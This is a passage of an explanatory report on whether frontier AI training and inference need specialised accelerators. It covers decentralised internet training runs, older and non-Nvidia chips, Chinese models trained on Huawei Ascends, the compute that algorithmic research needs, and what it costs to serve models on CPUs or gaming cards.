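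Lidin and colleagues also report on Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research that was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using invited participants' machines connected over the internet. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, so completing a large run doesn't guarantee a good model. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims an earlier and larger record with a 107-billion-parameter model trained in July 2025. The claim is based on the number of parameters, but compute depends equally on the number of tokens.

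Pluralis-8B is closer to a test of gaming cards. Avraham and colleagues report that it ran for 40 days, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and ended close in quality to a reference run in a data centre. For each unit of peak computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. That corresponds to a utilisation of about 22%, near the 18% assumed in the 1.9-million-card example.

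Most of the 330 contributors had consumer GPUs, but they may have supplied only a small part of the computing power. In a snapshot of the run's public dashboard, Pluralis attributed 92% of the power to its own machines and 8% to contributors. The total was equivalent to about 29 H100s, and the contributors' share was equivalent to about 11 RTX 5090s. The proportions may have changed later in the run.

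The firmest evidence for training a large model on scattered gaming cards is therefore the company's earlier run, Node0-7.5B. Pluralis counted more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world in that run. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the run processed only 36.6 billion tokens. Grok 4's training used about 300,000 times as much compute.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may suit scattered machines better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. Machines generating attempts don't need to communicate with one another, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that this took four times as much compute as adjusting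 the parameters. Generating attempts is similar to running a finished model, which home computers can already do with smaller models.

### How far internet training can scale

Large companies are also studying training across several sites, for different reasons. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes their plans from community runs over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Such a run would still use data-centre chips, with dedicated fibre between buildings.

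Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. The internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller, and at those rates would need five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thought bandwidth would probably not stop them, since developers had yet to combine many of the known ways to save it. Epoch AI was more doubtful that anyone could gather enough chips.

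Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how many chips a decentralised network might attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, which is enough to train GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

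The lower precedent is the better guide to what volunteers with gaming cards might do. Bitcoin's miners bought specialised machines because mining pays, and a network that paid as well for AI training would probably attract data-centre GPUs first, as Covenant-72B did. Growth also appears to have slowed since Epoch AI estimated it at 20-fold a year. At that rate, the record a year after Consilience would have been close to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twelve times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much as Consilience, and the runs that Pluralis completed later in 2026 were much smaller.

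## Does frontier training need the newest accelerators, or Nvidia's?

Developers have trained frontier models on accelerators that were several years old, and on accelerators designed by companies other than Nvidia. These cases test whether frontier training needs new chips or Nvidia's, and how many chips it needs. They don't weaken the claim that it needs specialised hardware, because these accelerators still have matrix units, fast memory and fast links.

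### How long accelerators stay in use

CSET's figure of at least a tenfold penalty for older AI chips is based on energy use. Their larger transistors draw more power for the same work, and in 2020 CSET expected the electricity bill to become unaffordable. Epoch AI later found that, for chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

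CSET and Epoch AI disagree less than these figures suggest, because they looked at different chips. The V100 has 12-nanometre transistors and Nvidia's later chips have smaller ones, so all of them count as state of the art under Khan's 16-nanometre limit. We can therefore infer little from the tenfold penalty about a company that still runs the previous generation of accelerators.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost. An H100 with its share of host processors, network and cooling draws about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs about $1,050 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip costs about $30,000. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips four years older than the H100 would need about 2.8 times as much electricity for the same work. That adds less than $2,000 a year for each H100's worth of work, so an owner has good reason to keep old chips running. The exception is a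 site with a fixed power supply, where new chips would do more work with the power the old ones use.

Someone buying older chips today faces a larger penalty. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years over the long run, so a four-year-old chip at its original price costs about three times as much as a new one for the same arithmetic. At the faster rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, it costs about five times as much. The 3.9-year figure therefore mostly reflects what companies do with chips they already own. It also overstates how long companies keep starting new training runs on those chips, since a model comes out months after its training begins.

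### One generation old, or half the size

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the extra cost of training on older chips. Its report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the H200, the best of Nvidia's Hopper generation, with the newer B300. Per dollar, the H200 provides about 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B300 and similar memory bandwidth, so a training cluster of H200s costs around 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

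This penalty would grow if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support but its Hopper chips don't. A cluster of Hopper H200s would then deliver about a fifth as much performance per dollar as a cluster of Blackwell B300s. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company training large models this way.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examines the B30A, a new but deliberately cut-down chip that Nvidia planned for the Chinese market. It would have one processor die and four stacks of HBM, where the B300 has two dies and eight stacks, and would reportedly deliver half the performance at half the price. Halving each chip's speed does little to hold back a buyer who can get twice as many. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total arithmetic and memory bandwidth,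 presumably because twice as many chips have to be linked.

In both reports, IFP argues against selling the chips to China, so it has a reason to stress how useful the chips are. But the hardware leading companies were running at the time supports the estimates. In December 2025, Hopper chips were the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the Hoppers supplied over 70% of its computing power. IFP found no published model known to have been trained on Blackwells.

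That has probably changed. IFP expected Blackwells to overtake Hoppers in total installed computing power by the end of 2025. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three, so chips may leave frontier training sooner.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what a skilled team can do with a downgraded chip. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit arithmetic speed but less than half the bandwidth between chips. According to the company's technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. The arithmetic comes to

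6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each H800 therefore sustained about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek designed the model around the slow links to avoid a severe loss of utilisation. For example, it limited traffic by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. The run used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4's and a 150th as much as Grok 4's, so it is better evidence about efficiency than about training at the largest scale.

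### Frontier models without Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre. The run made useful progress 93% of the time, after accounting for failures and restarts. Gemini 2.5 was a leading model of 2025, but the v5p came out in 2023 and its 16-bit peak, 459 trillion FLOP/s, is less than half that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

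Google's current training chip, Ironwood, no longer has that disadvantage. It peaks at 2,307 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, about the same as a B300, and up to 9,216 of them can work together over Google's own links.

Google was well into designing its first training TPU in May 2016, before the transformer was published. By 2026 transformers made up 74% of Google's internal workload on its training TPUs, and the chip's basic design had not changed, although sceptics had warned that such a specialised chip would become obsolete as neural networks changed. This account comes from the engineers who built the TPU, but the Gemini models support it. Hooker's hardware lottery may explain part of the success, since transformers rely on the large matrix multiplications that TPUs do best.

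There is less public evidence on Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic has said that it uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it calls Amazon its primary training partner. But it has not published how much of each Claude model's training ran on each type of chip, so Trainium's contribution is hard to isolate.

Smaller developers have trained on hardware that differs more from the usual design. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred language models trained on up to 64 systems from Cerebras, an American company that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. A separate memory unit stores the model's parameters and sends them to the processors as needed, which avoids much of the work of splitting a model among many chips.

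A developer can therefore do without Nvidia if it writes or adopts different software. It would still depend on the rest of the supply chain, because Google and Amazon also rely on TSMC to make their chips and on the same few companies for HBM.

### Models trained on Chinese accelerators

Chinese developers have tried to replace American chips entirely. Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best AI chip in late 2025, has specifications not far behind those of Nvidia's Hopper chips. IFP calculates that the H200, a Hopper chip, has about 32% more processing power, 50% more memory bandwidth, and about 16% more processing power per dollar. IFP also says that Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and that Chinese companies had trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

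In January 2026 the state-owned carrier China Telecom released TeleChat3, trained on Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) reports that the largest version has 105 billion parameters, 4.7 billion of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That implies about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, slightly more than GPT-3 used. China Telecom did not disclose the training's failure rate or efficiency.

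The largest claim came in June 2026 from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 Chinese-made processors. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, called it the largest yet trained on domestic hardware. An average of about 48 billion parameters are active for each token. Reports put the training data at more than 30 trillion or more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about

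6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

or slightly less with the lower figure. This is three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used, half as much as GPT-4 and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4.

The model reportedly performs close to leading Western models in some areas. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It trailed the Google and OpenAI models on science and instruction-following tests, in some cases by a wide margin.

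Meituan is the only source for the claim about the hardware. The company did not name the chipmaker, and The Decoder noted at the time that outsiders could not yet download the model. If it were released, they could check its quality but not which chips had trained it.

Meituan had to overcome hardware faults, communication errors, a shortage of memory and unstable numerical results, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). Its engineers say that automatic recovery and other changes cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. They rewrote basic operations so that repeated calculations gave identical results, which made errors easier to find. They also report a 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation, but do not give the resulting level.

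Their figure for speed allows a rough estimate. At 1 trillion tokens a day, the cluster performed

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Meituan got about 67 trillion FLOP/s from each chip, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800. It used 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek and trained about five times as fast. Its engineers mention Huawei's communication library, which suggests that the chips were Ascends. If they were all 910Cs, which have a 16-bit peak of about 750 trillion FLOP/s, utilisation was around 9%. If they were all 910Bs, which have about half that peak, it was about 18%. The true figures could be higher, because Meituan says the speed exceeded 1 trillion tokens a day and some of the 50,000 chips may have been doing other work.

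China Telecom has published more engineering detail about its next series in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which describes training a 285-billion-parameter model, with 17 billion active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but has less capacity for other calculations and less memory bandwidth. Each layer of a network adds some of those other calculations, so the team chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones and trained about 10% faster. The team also found that the CPUs in each server sometimes delivered instructions late, which left other chips idle. Reserving CPU cores for training raised speed by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

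The report on Xing 4 is also a developer's own account, but it is more convincing than a press release because it describes the hardware's weaknesses so specifically. Faisal (2026) reports in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* that China Telecom released the model's weights in November 2026. The company says it is now training models with over a trillion parameters on Ascends.

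*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes similar difficulties in training a model that handles both text and images. The team had to replace parts of its GPU software to run the model on Ascends, and found that each chip's memory was the main limit on training. Huawei has published the training code for its own openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Other Ascend owners can therefore test the training process themselves.

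Several reports of success with Ascends concern post-training, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs was used to post-train DeepSeek's largest model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes similar work on the DeepSeek-V4 family. Post-training on 1,000 chips is a much easier test than pretraining on tens of thousands. In June, less than a month before Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were struggling with training.

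### Can better design make up for older manufacturing?

Chinese chipmakers also lack access to the most advanced factories. How much this limits their chips depends on how much of an accelerator's speed comes from its manufacturing process. The industry labels processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning more densely packed transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines whether a better design could let a 12 nm chip match Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, and H100, made at 5 nm.

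The article first estimates what manufacturing contributes by itself. It divides a program's running time into operations limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth, and by latency, meaning delays that neither faster arithmetic nor faster memory removes. If these take up shares a, b and d of the time, and a new process speeds them up by factors A, B and D, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (a/A + b/B + d/D)

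Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and runs it about 2.2 times as fast, so A is 14.5. B is 1, because a designer can attach the same HBM to either chip. The article's example for language models has shares of 64%, 26% and 10%. With a D of about 2.6, the calculation is

1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of manufacturing progress make the whole program only 2.9 times as fast, because operations limited by memory do not speed up. The equivalent speedup from 12 nm to 5 nm is 2.6 times.

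This result depends heavily on the share of time spent on arithmetic. The 64% figure comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Large training runs multiply bigger matrices and probably spend a larger share of their time on arithmetic. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory the other 10%, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the program about six times as fast.

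The second part of the article tests a design called Galileo, which consists of many simple cores that pass data directly to one another. It leaves out circuits that a GPU needs for other kinds of work. The researchers did not build the chip. They simulated its performance on a standard set of AI tasks and compared it with measured and published results for Nvidia's chips:

| | Galileo against the A100 | Galileo against the H100 |
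|---|---|---|
| Chip area (mm²) | 498 against 840 | 830 against 840 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 against 312 | 590 against 756 |
| Average training speed | 2.2 times the A100's | 1.1 times the H100's |
| Work per watt in training | 6 times the A100's | 3 times the H100's |

The comparison with the A100 is encouraging for a country with older factories, but the comparison with the H100 is much closer. Galileo lost to the H100 at training BERT, the task most like training a frontier model. The researchers attribute this to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which they say Galileo could also adopt.

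Even if the simulation is accurate, it covers only training on a single machine, and the results leave out the work of writing software for a new chip. The H100 figures are also for a version that peaks at 756 trillion FLOP/s, while the version used elsewhere in these comparisons reaches 989 trillion. The larger Galileo would have about a quarter of the B300's 16-bit peak, and it could not be enlarged to match the B300 because it already fills nearly the maximum area that a factory can print as one chip. A developer would therefore need roughly four of them for each B300, and each one would also need HBM.

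### Getting enough chips

Huawei made about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, but each of its chips is much less powerful than one of Nvidia's best. IFP treats about five Ascend 910Cs as equal to one B300. By that measure, it cites estimates that Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to 40,000–146,000 B300s. American firms' output was equivalent to 3.67 million, so Huawei produced 1–4% as much computing capacity. IFP expected 1–2% for 2026.

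HBM is one of the main obstacles. Epoch AI described it as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production worldwide in late 2025. IFP estimated that China made almost none in 2025 and would make enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. A cluster of 50,000 such chips would use almost a fifth of that supply. China also had trouble making processor dies. Reportedly, 5–20% of the Ascend chips manufactured were usable, compared with probably 60–80% of Blackwell chips.

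Huawei had made up part of the shortfall with foreign components. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, all stockpiled before the United States tightened its restrictions. The "domestic" chips used to train a model may therefore be Chinese designs with foreign components. Such a model shows that developers can do without Nvidia, but not that China can produce the hardware alone.

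There are signs that China is making more of its own HBM, including LineShine's reported use of it. But Huawei still could not meet Chinese demand at the time of its 2026 conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's planned Ascend 960DT should reach 2,000 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers in early 2027, which is about equal to the H200's speed on dense matrices. That would put Huawei roughly three years behind. Tom's Hardware says the Ascend has half the H200's speed because it uses Nvidia's higher figure for sparse matrices. Even the Ascend 980, planned for 2029, would have less than half the 8-bit speed of the R200 that Nvidia planned for late 2026.

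China is therefore trying to compensate for slower chips by using more of them. In October 2026, Chinese state media reported the debut of the hardware for Sugon 8000, a system that can link more than 100,000 domestic accelerators. Wang and Ma (2026) write in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that more than 20 applications have run on the full system. Their examples are scientific, such as weather and materials research, and they do not name any frontier language model trained on it.

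The usefulness of such a cluster depends on how busy its chips are kept. If 100,000 accelerators each achieved the 67 trillion FLOP/s estimated for LongCat-2.0, repeating Grok 4's training run would take about 2.4 years. If they were Ascend 910Cs running at 40% of their peak speed, it would take a little over six months.

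## Do experiments and running finished models need accelerators as much as large training runs do?

Most of the computing that goes into a frontier model happens outside its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

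| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because one model family, Hailuo, accounts for much of the company's estimated training cost. Without Hailuo, the figure drops to about 12%.

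A developer forced onto substitute hardware would therefore pay the cost penalty on its whole research budget. If the penalty were a factor of two, OpenAI's 2024 research would have cost an extra $5 billion, with only about $500 million of that coming from the final training runs. But the penalty varies, because different kinds of work put different demands on the hardware.

### Can small experiments find better algorithms?

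Small experiments train models that fit on one machine. They are limited mainly by arithmetic speed and don't need a fast network, so gaming cards handle them well. If most useful ideas come from such experiments, a developer without accelerators could still do much of the research.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. From the original papers, he estimated the total FLOP of each innovation's experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it.

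The transformer is on his list. Its inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, and their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single RTX 5090 could do that much computation in just over two days at the speed Luo and colleagues measured. The 128-core CPU with matrix units would need less than five days at 40% utilisation.

Other innovations need little computation but many chips, because checking that a method works across hundreds of chips requires having that many. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training state over many processors, took a negligible number of FLOP, but the hardware used had a combined peak of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, about the same as 50 H100s.

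The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which can do as much arithmetic as 4,700 RTX 5090s. A large company or a government could obtain that much hardware, but most university laboratories could not.

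In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reach a less encouraging conclusion for researchers with little compute. They took an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the gain came from. First they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it took to reach the same error. Most changes gave less than a twofold saving. The combined saving from these changes and the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of language network, was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold.

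They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors grow with scale and make up 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. A developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen about a 20-fold gain from the same decade of research, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's Law. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

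The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett counts what it took to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the method helps a developer training at a given scale. The transformer is consistent with both studies, since its inventors needed only eight chips and developers with thousands of chips benefited from it most.

Small experiments don't always show researchers which ideas will work at scale. They could for the transformer, because its lead over the LSTM was already large at the scales of 2017. They were less reliable for the balance between model size and data. OpenAI researchers published a rule for that balance in 2020, and later work traced the rule's errors partly to the small size of the models behind it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the cost of testing whether ideas work at scale as one reason why laboratories with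 the most compute have an advantage in research, although a shortage of compute can also push others towards more efficient designs.

Both studies have large gaps. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale, and OpenAI's spending suggests that these could be most of the cost. He also notes that researchers short of compute would use it more carefully, which would reduce the amount they need. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude from very small LSTMs, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. Neither study covers post-training or the unpublished methods of closed laboratories.

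On this evidence, researchers can invent algorithms without accelerators. But finding out which ones work in a frontier model takes a lot of computing and requires much the same hardware as frontier training.

### How quickly does the required compute fall?

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI collected estimates of the rate that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies about 2.1-fold, and the 2024 study they started from is usually quoted at about threefold. Epoch AI gets about sixfold from its own index of model capabilities. Its review of the subject gives a rate of around tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author says the answer might change from day to day.

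The estimates vary partly because the data are poor, since developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. The estimates also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several estimates of three- to fourfold a year agree only by coincidence, because some concern training and one concerns the cost of running models. The running-cost estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

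The highest rates of algorithmic progress are for catching up. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* is about the compute needed to match a capability that someone else already has. Followers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so a rate that depends on distillation is a poor guide to how much compute a developer would need to reach a new frontier alone.

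Better data also accounts for a large part of the gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design and datasets between 2019 and 2025, and found that the datasets mattered more in small-scale tests. Much of the work of improving datasets consists of running models to filter or write text, so its hardware needs are those of inference rather than training.

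Threefold progress each year compounds to about 240-fold over five years, while tenfold progress compounds to 100,000-fold. Any estimate of how long commodity hardware will take to reach today's frontier therefore depends heavily on which rate is right. Reasoning models complicate these estimates further, because they save training compute by doing more work each time someone uses them.

### Running a model for one person

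Inference has two phases. The model first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens together, so arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. It then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the processor must fetch the active parameters and the cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far. An accelerator's multipliers are mostly idle during this phase because fetching data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so substitutes do better here than at training.

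The speeds below are for different models, so they show what users can get but don't isolate the effect of the hardware. The last column is the time to write 50,000 tokens, the number an AI agent might need for a long task.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model with 2.8 trillion parameters | 40-core CPU | 0.85 | 16 hours |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | RTX 4090 | 30–40 | 21–28 minutes |
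| Qwen 3.6, 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | RTX 4090 | 100–120 | 7–8 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 accelerators, one user | 216 | 4 minutes |

The gaming-card speeds are approximate and come from a blog, Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026). The accelerator figure comes from the InferenceX benchmark, as reported in Morph's *InferenceX, explained*.

Memory size is the main obstacle to running a large model at home. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 335 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, ten times what an RTX 5090 holds. Some desktop computers have enough memory, including one Apple introduced in 2025 with up to 512 gigabytes and a bandwidth of about 0.8 terabytes a second. DeepSeek-V3's active parameters take up 18.5 gigabytes, so that machine could generate at most about 44 tokens a second, and the 128-core CPU server at most 33. Real speeds would be lower,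 but still usable for one person willing to wait.

### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

Most home users run smaller models, which have improved quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Grok 4, then the leading model, scored 87%.

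Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Its data for gaming cards end in August 2025. The closest figures for 2026 cover open models of any size, most of which are too large for one card. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

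Small models keep improving. Intelligibberish lists the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 at 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. But it notes that even DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash needs at least 33 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an RTX 5090 has. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by four months, so the total lag behind closed models would be nearly two years. Osman is an enthusiast for local AI and would probably underestimate the lag if anything, so the forecast is a reason to doubt that the lag is still 6 to 12 months for the most demanding work.

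Someone with a gaming card can run a model that matches last year's frontier models only because another developer had a cluster to train it on and chose to release it.

### Serving a million people

A company with many users can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. The cache doesn't offer the same saving, because every conversation has its own. If W is the size of the active parameters, K the size of one user's cache, b the number of users and B the memory bandwidth, then

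time per token ≥ (W + b × K) ÷ B

A model like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a W of 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds a cache of about 2.6 gigabytes. With one user, a B200 can write at most 110 tokens a second and the 128-core CPU 8.4. With 32 users, the limits are:

| | B200 | 128-core CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched per token step | 154 gigabytes | 154 gigabytes |
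| Tokens per second for each user | 52 | 4 |
| Tokens per second in total | 1,660 | 127 |
| Time to read one 8,000-token prompt | 0.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Serving 32 people together raises total output about 15-fold and only halves the speed for each person. A home user running a model alone therefore leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused. Morph reports measuring the same effect with B200s serving DeepSeek V4 Pro to 64 users at once. Each user received 40 tokens a second, for a total of 2,560, which is 12 times the output of the single-user run on B300s. However, users waited 4.25 seconds for the first token instead of 0.35.

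The B200 writes 13 times as many tokens as the CPU, which is the ratio of their memory bandwidths. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200 and costs about five times as much as a top CPU, so it writes a little under three times as many tokens per dollar of chip price, not counting the memory the CPU's owner must buy. That penalty is moderate, but serving many users on CPUs would take a lot of hardware and power. A million simultaneous users would need about 31,000 B200s drawing 31 megawatts. Matching their output would take about 410,000 CPUs drawing 205 megawatts, with the model split across groups of 13 CPUs. A CPU working alone would serve two or three users at about 8 tokens a second each.

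Such delays matter more for agents than for chatbots. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* notes that one task can become dozens of model calls as an agent searches, uses tools and checks its work. Each call may have to wait for the previous one to finish, and processing the results of earlier steps takes arithmetic as well as bandwidth. A company selling CPU-based agents would need hours for tasks that a rival using accelerators finishes in minutes.

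Suppliers now design hardware around the difference between reading a prompt and writing a response. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which uses separate GPUs for the two phases. Epoch AI has introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and links between chips as well as FLOP/s.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

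Reinforcement learning combines inference with training, because the model has to generate many attempts before the developer can adjust its parameters. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning runs chips at no more than 20% of their peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining on H800s. Scattered machines can generate the attempts, as INTELLECT-2's did, and it matters less if any single attempt is slow. But each machine, or each closely linked group, must hold the whole model, which rules out single gaming cards for the largest models. Updating the parameters still requires linked chips with plenty of memory.

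This matters for frontier work because reinforcement learning has become a main source of progress. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. Someone with a strong open-weight model could try the same without pretraining. They would still need a great deal of inference, and agents can work for hours on each attempt. A developer on slow hardware might have enough total computing power but complete far fewer rounds of improvement than its rivals.

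Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset, takes much less compute. The four RTX 4090s that would take six years to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 640 billion tokens could fine-tune it on 100 million tokens in about eight hours. Memory is the limit for fine-tuning, so a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would need a larger cluster or a method that changes only a few of its parameters.

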